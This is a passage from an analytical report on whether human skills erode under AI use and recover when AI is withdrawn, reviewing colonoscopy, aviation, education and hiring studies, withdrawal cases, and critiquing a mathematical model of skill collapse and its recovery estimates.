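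Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done on days when it was off. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The results from the days when the software was on make the fall harder to interpret. On those days doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. In a previous trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same in Poland, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21 per cent of those examinations without it, close to their rate on the days when it was off. Detection had therefore apparently fallen on both kinds of day, perhaps because the doctors had lost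 skill, or perhaps because the patients were different.

The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. Clinics used the spare capacity to examine people from their waiting lists, so the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

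A few doctors account for most of the result. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 per cent to 22.4, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The men's drop could easily be chance. The clinics that started with the highest rates also fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

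A Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after the clinics removed it. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The Norwegian figures below count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the table is useful only for comparing changes along each row.

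| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after first using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse without AI after using it than before. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end, five more often, and two about as often. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23.

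Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors worked unaided on days between days with AI, whereas the Norwegians did so after the software was gone. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when no box appears, then search carefully again once the boxes stop for good. On this view, the Polish doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, which fits this explanation.

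Evidence from Japan counts against that explanation. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without it during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 of their examinations over three years. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53, far more than in the Polish or Norwegian studies, but notes that the study was not randomised. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill.

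Two of the three studies therefore found no deskilling, and the Polish study's finding of deskilling has serious rival explanations. That finding is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided work, but weak evidence that AI destroys an experienced doctor's skill within three months.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors might have been expected to improve in the 17 months that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change. These doctors may already have reached their plateau, as some other studies of trainees suggest. The software may also have slowed their learning, but nobody can tell without a comparison group of trainees who never used it.

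### Pilots' hands and pilots' judgement

Airlines worried about skill loss long before hospitals did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed.

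*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a 38 per cent failure rate from this research in a mathematical model of skill loss. Among 16 pilots, that would be six people. Casner and colleagues also tested the pilots only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. But airline pilots must demonstrate these skills to qualify, so some loss is the most likely explanation.

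Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Supervising the automation evidently preserved these skills only if the pilots kept working out for themselves what it should do next. This matters for AI because much of the work it takes over is judgement. A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still practises steering the camera, but the software does part of the searching. A hospital that tested only how well its doctors handled the instrument might not notice that they had become worse at searching.

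### People who learn with AI from the start

Experiments on learners have produced clearer results than those on experts, partly because learners are easier to assign to groups at random. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

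Pupils with the ordinary version did 48 per cent better in practice than the control group, who practised without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam, so the hints avoided the loss but did not help pupils learn more.

The trial can't show that giving answers caused the whole loss, because teachers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the ordinary version solved only about half of the problems correctly. Some pupils may have done badly in the exam because they had studied wrong answers. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which might help pupils learn or might only mean that the answers they copy are more often right.

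A trial from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found a similar gap among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers need to do when they check AI-written code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

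Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored much better than those who let it write or repair the code. This suggests that people can still learn while using AI if they ask it to explain. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence that choice by changing the price of help. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, one group could pay a few points for a simulated AI helper to reveal the correct place of one object. A second group was charged nearly twice as much for the same help, and a third had no helper. At the end, all three groups solved more puzzles alone.

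All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, so no group lost skill. The group without help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this pattern if help kept people from developing some of the skill, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap-help group and the group without help was significant only by a loose statistical standard, and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. People in the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without help.

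Wu and colleagues also found that predicting people's unaided speed from their speed with the helper gave estimates that were too high. Bastani's pupils who used the ordinary version made a similar mistake about themselves, as they did not think they had learned less. A manager who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work would probably overestimate their unaided ability too. This supports the premise that a grantor may not notice that taking a task back is getting harder.

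Each of these experiments lasted a few hours at most and tested people soon afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce any restriction on AI, but the leading international contests for students ban it and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results suggest that these international contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out people who use it instead of practice. The two groups can produce the same work on the website, so only a test without AI separates them. However, people who want to win such contests have an unusually strong reason to practise, and a junior employee with a deadline may have a much weaker one.

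AI can also improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from an active class on the same material, and in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, but it compared the tutor with good teaching, which makes the result more impressive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. In 37 per cent of the accounts, developers described work previously beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey did not test whether they could use those skills without AI.

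The purpose of the tool seems to matter a great deal. Kestin's tutor and Bastani's hint-giving version were meant to teach, whereas most AI systems at work are meant to get the job done. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find unaided ability either flat or lower after people use AI, though much depends on the design. It also notes that nobody has shown a loss of learning across whole populations. The experiments that can test unaided ability are too small to cover a profession, and AI companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't measure what those people could do alone.

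### Where the next experts would come from

Many professions train experts by hiring juniors to do simple work and giving them harder tasks as they improve. If AI does the simple work, employers may stop hiring juniors, who would then miss this training however well AI could have taught them on the job.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), studied employment in the records of a large American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, they put employment of these young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement of workers overall.

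The fall has other possible causes. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. The fall also began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most firms could have reorganised their work around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed some of these objections by comparing young workers at the same firm in jobs more and less exposed to AI, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm equally. They still found a gap, including outside the technology industry. But a firm short of money might cut its junior programmers before its junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

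A study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) compared American firms that had begun adopting generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters while senior employment did not, mostly because of slower hiring rather than dismissals. Adopters may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. But if the finding is right, it is worrying for the supply of experts, because fewer people would start in the junior jobs where they could gain expertise.

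Other research found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours from AI chatbots. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT than during earlier technological changes. Neither result rules out a problem for the young, because a study of the whole workforce can easily miss a change confined to people in their early twenties. AI systems have also become much more capable since the Danish data ended in 2024.

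Even a large and lasting fall in junior hiring would not necessarily produce a shortage of experts. Let x be the fall in hiring, y the change in the share of juniors who eventually become experts, and z the fall in the number of experts that employers need, all as fractions. A shortage eventually follows if:

(1 − x)(1 + y) < 1 − z

If firms hire 20 per cent fewer juniors, but AI helps those juniors learn and the share who become experts rises by a tenth, the supply of new experts falls by only 12 per cent. If AI instead leaves their skills unformed and the share falls by a tenth, the supply falls by 28 per cent. The trials of pupils and programmers suggest that the share could rise or fall, but no study has measured it over a career.

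The fall in hiring also leads to a loss of skills only if fewer people learn the work across the whole profession. A junior whom one firm turns away may learn it at another, and older people may enter from other careers. Some newcomers to programming learn on open-source projects, which anyone can join. That may be getting harder, since *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme in which newcomers work on such projects under a mentor.

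If AI also takes over the experts' work, z rises, and the reversal cost may rise without the usual signs of a shortage, such as unfilled posts and rising wages. The profession could still have far too few people to take the work back, because that would require as many experts as it would need without AI, which may be close to the number it had before AI arrived.

Even if employers foresaw a shortage, each would have a reason to leave the training to others. A firm that spends years training a junior may lose her to a rival that pays a little more, because the rival has no training costs to recover. This problem is much older than AI, but it mattered less when juniors did enough useful work to pay for part of their training, and AI reduces the value of that work.

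The delay makes the problem harder to correct. A profession of 3,000 experts who each train for 10 years and then work for 30 needs 100 new experts a year to replace those who retire. If employers cut their intake so that only 80 a year will qualify, the number of experts stays at 3,000 for the first 10 years, because people who started earlier are still finishing their training. After that it falls by 20 a year. By year 15 the profession has lost only 100 experts, about 3 per cent, and employers might only be starting to notice. If they restore the old intake at once, the number still falls for another 10 years, to 2,700.

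## Whether lost skills return when automation is withdrawn

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using a program that had automated one of its most complicated tasks, and its accountants had to do the work by hand again. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, who described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), knew of no earlier research on how such a withdrawal affects people's skills. The program was ordinary accounting software, much simpler than today's AI systems, but it had taken over work that requires judgement.

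### An accounting firm without its software

The task concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery, which lose value over time. Finnish firms record this loss, or depreciation, under one set of rules in their accounts and another in their tax returns. The two figures can diverge for years, and the gap becomes very hard to trace if nobody records it. The program calculated both figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form.

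Rinta-Kahila and colleagues first wrote that the firm had used the program for more than a decade. A later paper based on more interviews, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), dates the program's introduction to 2008, which means the firm had used it for seven years. The later date is probably right, because the paper also describes the system the firm used before 2008.

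The accountants trusted the program because it hardly ever made a mistake, and they rarely looked at its explanations of its calculations. As a precaution, the firm sent an accountant to outside training and had them teach the others. One colleague remembered not paying attention in these sessions because the program would apply any new tax rule anyway. The trained accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

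Managers dropped the program because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. They did not know how much it did, and the accountants could not fully tell them. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one said. For example, the program had been allocating the differences between the two depreciation figures. Another accountant recalled that people had called this function a "luxury feature" and left it out of the new system. The accountants then had to manage depreciation in spreadsheets, and nobody made the allocations.

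The mistake came to light only months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the differences and correct the reports.

The firm had therefore underestimated the cost of taking the work back. A manager who knows that staff have forgotten a step can pay to retrain them, but here the staff no longer knew, or had never known, that the step existed, so nobody could plan for it.

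### How the accountants relearned the work

The accountants read tax regulations and the old program's manual. They could still open past clients' records in the program, so they copied its report forms into spreadsheets and worked out the method from the results. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It also had the accountants write manuals for their successors. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues.

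They had help that another organisation might lack. The vendor was still in business and willing to sell advice, and they could check their work against the old program's correct output. A firm that stopped using an AI model could also keep the model's past output, but would probably find the method harder to recover. Someone can rebuild a depreciation calculation in a spreadsheet because it follows written rules, but an AI model's judgement of an insurance claim may follow no rule that anyone could write down.

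One of the accountants had never managed fixed assets before the firm bought the program, so she was learning the work for the first time. A colleague with 15 years at the firm had once done it by hand and was relearning it. Neither paper compares how quickly the two of them learned, but research on memory suggests that the experienced colleague had an advantage. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of meaningless syllables in the 1880s, found that relearning a list after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning it originally. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported on 733 people who had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a good deal in the first few years, but much of what remained lasted for decades.

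The accounting case is weak evidence. Only three of the people interviewed for the first paper had used both systems, and the second paper draws on four employees who had lost skills themselves. Nobody ever tested them. They also disliked the extra work and had argued for bringing the automation back, so they had a reason to stress how hard it was to work without it. The errors in the accounts are stronger evidence, because outsiders found them. But even a highly skilled accountant might have assumed that the new system was making the allocations, so some of the trouble may have come from a badly planned changeover.

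Once the accountants had begun to recover their skills, the firm tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the task again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote the accounting manager as saying that margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go". He also thought the return to manual work had been good for the staff's competence.

Institutions can also recover skills after nearly all their experts have retired. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the effort to solve the problem had cost $69 million. The engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed.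 The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. Like the Finnish accountants, the engineers had to learn what the task involved before they could do it, but they needed years rather than generations.

### Withdrawals of AI services

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that switching off an AI system does not bring back the human ability it displaced. An organisation may still be short of skilled staff, and the remaining staff may doubt their own judgement. But Frimpong cites the 2018 paper on the Finnish firm for this claim, and the two AI cases in *AI Debris* add little evidence. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down women's applications, but no verified account describes how its recruiters worked afterwards. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry documented the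 harm to those families in detail, but that harm does not show whether officials could still assess claims without the algorithm.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from the end of March 2023 until 28 April, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose at the same time, so some of the programmers probably went back to using ChatGPT.

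In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a more mixed effect. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less routine work done. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often misled beginners. The ban provides little evidence about lost skills, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months and few programmers could have forgotten much in that time.

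We can learn even less about unaided work from the withdrawals of 2026. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government in court. The order did not require anyone to work without AI, since agencies could buy it from Anthropic's competitors. The six months are a rough guide to how long a very large customer thought it needed to change supplier.

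On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

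Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the suspension. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that customers kept access to all its other models. An Estonian news report, am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), says that existing sessions ended with an error and new ones opened with the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. Software that sent requests directly to Fable 5 stopped working until its developers switched it to another model. Britain's minister for AI raised the question of technological sovereignty in response, but the suspension left no British firm without AI.

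OpenAI announced another withdrawal in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. OpenAI intends to end Cursor's access to its models and has proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor also offers models from other developers, so its users will mostly have to switch to one of those.

| Withdrawal | Duration | What users could turn to | Did they have to work unaided? |
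|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting program, 2015 | permanent | spreadsheets, the vendor's consultants | largely |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | about four weeks | ways round the block, other AI tools | some of them, briefly |
| Anthropic's models in US agencies, 2026 | no end date | other suppliers' models | no |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 18 days | Anthropic's other models | no |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, planned for November 2026 | no end date | other developers' models | no |

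These cases suggest that customers can usually change AI supplier within days or months, but they don't show how long customers would need to resume doing the work without AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial provides more relevant evidence. Its doctors did about as well after the clinics removed the software as before the clinics introduced it, but they had used it for less than a year and a half.

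A firm that changes supplier can also end up working without automation. The Finnish firm thought it was replacing one program with another, but later found that the new one did less. The same could happen to a customer who moves from a strong AI model to a weaker one, if the weaker model fails at part of the job and nobody on the staff remembers how to do it.

### A model in which skills collapse

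Since nobody has followed a long period of AI use and then a complete withdrawal, Park and colleagues tried to work out mathematically what would happen. Their model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1. H is people's skill at a task, and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. A third quantity, K, measures how capable the AI is, and stays fixed. If everyone behaves alike, the two equations are:

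dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the change in skill. People learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows for education and lets someone with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate.

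The second equation gives the change in delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K greater than H), and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term adds social pressure of strength δ, so people also delegate more because others do.

The model has two stable states. In one, people are fully skilled and delegate nothing. This state is stable as long as K is below 1, because people who are better than the AI have no reason to start delegating. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything. This state is always stable, because people never practise and the AI always does the work better.

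A tipping point lies between the two stable states. Skill and delegation don't change there, but a small push either way sends both towards one of the stable states. With the paper's standard settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI of capability 0.5, the tipping point is at a skill of 0.77 and delegation of 27 per cent. If the AI's capability rises to 0.85, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.94 and delegation of 9 per cent. People with a better AI can therefore delegate much less before their skill begins to collapse.

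### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people for 200 steps at 50 levels of AI capability (K) to find the level at which skill falls sharply. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and below 0.05 when K was 0.95. The drop was steepest near K = 0.85, and under other settings this point ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

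In the equations, the skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulated collapse at a lower K to random fluctuations, which push individuals past the tipping point one by one. But the simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work. At a K of 0.85, the equations lead from that starting point to complete dependence even without random fluctuations. The threshold therefore depends partly on the starting point, and more skilled people might have withstood a better AI. The simulations also include the scope of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

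Park and colleagues admit that the threshold is "a model-derived hypothesis" and that the evidence so far supports their forgetting rates but not the sudden collapse. Even the rates are doubtful, because one comes from the trial with Turkish pupils, who had learned less than their classmates but had not forgotten anything.

The model is also hard to disprove. Park and colleagues estimate K by comparing AI and expert scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. On this measure GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, so the collapse should have begun by now. But they don't say how long a step lasts. The 200 steps would end in early 2027 if each lasts a week, or in late 2039 if each lasts a month.

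### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues describe complete dependence as practically irreversible. They estimate that recovery would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. They argue that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. Suppose people have no skill left and someone takes the AI away completely, so that D stays at zero. The forgetting term disappears, leaving:

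dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Moving everything that involves H to one side gives:

dH / ((H + ε)(1 − H)) = α dt

The fraction on the left splits into two simpler ones:

1 / ((H + ε)(1 − H)) = (1 / (1 + ε)) × (1 / (H + ε) + 1 / (1 − H))

Adding up both sides from a skill of zero to a skill of h then gives the time needed:

t = ln((h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))) / (α(1 + ε))

Half of full skill corresponds to h = 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.51/0.005 = 102. Its logarithm is 4.62, and dividing by 1.01 gives a recovery time of about 4.58/α, less than a twentieth of 100/α.

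| Skill regained, starting from zero | Time needed | With α = 0.05 | With α = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.48/α | 50 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 4.58/α | 92 | 352 |
| 0.9 | 6.75/α | 135 | 519 |

Park and colleagues state in their supplement that reaching half of full skill takes about 100/α time units, or 2,000 when α is 0.05, but their equation gives 92. The estimate is too high because it assumes that people keep learning at their very slow starting speed, whereas in the equation each gain in skill speeds up further learning. Even at a constant starting speed, it would take only 1,000 time units. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε, which is close to 92.

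People who still have a tenth of full skill when the AI is withdrawn need 42 units of time to reach half, compared with 92 for those who start from nothing. More than half of the time those starting from nothing need to reach half skill is therefore spent regaining the first tenth. An organisation could recover much faster by keeping even a little of the old skill. The Finnish firm had tried to do this with its one trained accountant, but the accountant left.

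The claim about centuries depends on a much lower α. Park and colleagues estimated α at 0.013 by fitting the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 on PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They do not state the unit of time, but the test dates imply years, so getting from no skill to half would take about 350 years.

The fitted rate is far too slow to describe how children learn in school. On the model's scale, the average OECD pupil in 2003 had a skill of about 0.64. At the fitted rate, a child starting with no skill would need nearly 400 years of undisturbed practice to reach that level, but real pupils reached it after about ten years of school. To match them, α would have to be about 0.5, roughly 40 times the fitted value. Recovery from nothing to half would then take about nine years.

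The fitted value is probably so low because it describes how national average scores changed as the internet spread, which is little guide to how fast a teacher can train a class. Park and colleagues used the share of people online in each country as a stand-in for delegation, and they acknowledge that many other things also affected the scores over those two decades.

The same fit puts the forgetting rate, β, at 0.004 a year, so a society that delegated everything for ten years would lose only about 4 per cent of its skill. Getting both a collapse within a decade and a recovery lasting centuries requires combining a fast forgetting rate from one set of data with a slow learning rate from another.

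Recovery could still take very long if a skill vanished everywhere at once, along with its teachers and records. The model can represent this with a smaller ε, but cutting ε to a tenth lengthens the time needed to return to half skill by only about 50 per cent. The simulated people cannot teach one another, and newcomers arrive with the group's average skill. Real people with teachers and textbooks should recover faster.

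### Why people might stay dependent

If skills return within a reasonable time once the AI has gone, the permanence in the model must come mainly from the second equation. Suppose people with a skill of 0.05 try to practise by doing half of the work themselves, while an AI of capability 0.85 remains available. With the standard settings, their skill grows by less than 0.001 in the next step, while their delegation rises from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent because the AI is so much better than they are. After a few more steps they hardly practise at all.

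In the model, people could recover their skill, but they have no reason to spend a long time doing the work badly while the AI could do it well. The loss is therefore irreversible in practice, as it is for a ruler who could rebuild his army but would not risk the years of weakness.

The Finnish accountants recovered their skills because their managers left them no alternative. When the accountants asked for the automation back, the managers refused at first because they thought accountants should understand the work themselves. If the old program had still been on their computers, the accountants might never have opened the tax regulations.

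However, withdrawing automation completely is a harsh way to restore skill. A hospital can't stop reading scans while its radiologists retrain, so it has to keep the AI and make them practise alongside it. This is much easier to do before they have lost the skill.

### Compulsory practice

Park and colleagues tested rules that make people do part of the work without AI. With an AI of capability 0.9, average skill ended at 0.16 without such a rule. It ended at 0.22 when people did 10% of the tasks themselves, 0.31 at 20%, 0.42 at 30% and 0.53 at 40%. Each additional 10% helped more than the one before, up to 30%, and the step from 30% to 40% helped about as much as the step from 20% to 30%.

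Park and colleagues emphasise that practising a fifth of the tasks preserves 92 per cent more skill than having no rule. That is true, but skill in their simulations still fell from 0.8 to 0.31 under this rule, a loss of more than 60 per cent. They write elsewhere that the same rule preserves the majority of human capability, which contradicts their own figures. Only the strictest rule they simulated kept average skill above half.

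Unreliable AI had a similar effect, because people had to do the work themselves whenever it failed. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13. But in the model, a failure does no harm beyond making the AI unavailable. In a real hospital, an unplanned failure could injure someone, while scheduled practice would exercise the same skills at a safer time.

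Aviation already has a mild version of such a rule. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended, but did not require, that airlines have their pilots fly by hand more often when the workload was low. Pilots can follow this advice without practising navigation, which gave them more trouble than handling the controls.

The amount of unaided work may matter less than what it involves. At the Finnish firm, training sessions held before 2015 did little for accountants who expected the software to handle any new rule. The later sessions worked better, probably because the accountants had real clients waiting for the answers. A useful exercise would therefore have staff complete whole cases, including the steps that the software normally performs without displaying them.

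Practice also takes time that people could spend on something else. Park and colleagues tried a version of the model with two skills, in which people used the time AI saved them on the first to improve the second. People gained slightly overall while the AI could do only the first, but they lost both skills once it could do both. Whether it makes sense to give up an old skill for a new one therefore depends on which tasks AI learns next.

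Park and colleagues assume that people get about 20 per cent less done on a day without AI. One such day a week would then reduce output by about 4 per cent, which many employers might accept as insurance. But if AI improves until people produce only half as much without it, the same day would reduce output by 10 per cent. The loss grows as people depend more on AI, so a firm under pressure from its competitors is most likely to drop the AI-free day when its staff most need the practice.

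## Infrastructure, interested groups and debt around AI

A firm whose staff have kept their skills may still find AI hard to give up, because it has rebuilt its operations around AI or because its customers and workers fight to keep it. A government may also hesitate to restrict AI if the people who financed it would lose too much. Most of the evidence so far concerns the companies that supply AI, because they publish accounts, while firms that use AI rarely report what they have dismantled.

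### Data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them. Market forecasts of capital investment by these four companies and Oracle total more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German account of a report by the credit-rating agency Fitch. Fitch expects somewhat less and thinks the spending will peak that year.

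This enormous sunk investment makes AI harder to give up for the infrastructure's owners than for its users. An insurer that stops using AI has no data centre to replace. It stops paying, and the data centre's owner has to find another customer.

The owner of AI chips can usually find another use for them when a customer leaves. A railway to a mine is worth little once the mine shuts, but a chip that processed insurance claims one day can run a rival developer's model the next. However, chips designed for AI are less useful for ordinary computing, so the owner has good alternatives only while somebody else wants AI. If many large customers left at once, all the owners would be looking for new ones.

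Much of the equipment also goes out of date quickly, whereas the Suez Canal still worked after nearly 90 years. About 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Suppose, with invented lifetimes, that chips lose their value evenly over 5 years and buildings over 25. Of every 100 spent in Microsoft's current proportions, 20 would be left after five years, compared with 40 in the earlier proportions. The owner of an AI data centre has to decide every few years whether to buy most of it again, and could stop at any of those points.

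Power stations and transmission lines last for decades. If a data centre closes, the utility that built them to supply it still has to recover the cost, and may charge its other customers more. Nearby households could therefore have a reason to want the data centre to stay open, even if they don't use AI.

### What the user dismantles

The user's sunk investment is easier to overlook. An organisation that hands work to AI may dismiss the staff who did it, stop keeping the records they used, and rewrite its procedures around the system's output. The old department is then like the trade routes that merchants stopped using once a harbour opened.

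Frimpong distinguishes the loss of human judgement from what he calls procedural debris, the routines that remain after a system is removed. An insurer could rehire every assessor it dismissed and still sort its claims into categories that an AI system had devised. Its records might also contain years of AI risk scores recorded as facts, which the assessors would have to either rely on or check one by one. Frimpong bases this mostly on earlier theory, not observed withdrawals, but the Finnish accounting firm had a similar problem when nobody knew which steps the old program had performed.

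The insurer's ability to withdraw from AI depends more on keeping its assessors than on the data centres. Without assessors, it can't withdraw, even if every data centre stays open. If it has kept them, along with their records and procedures, they can carry on after the data centres close, though more slowly. In the formula for sunk works, whether the department has been dismantled therefore determines q, the share of the service that the grantor can keep going without the holder.

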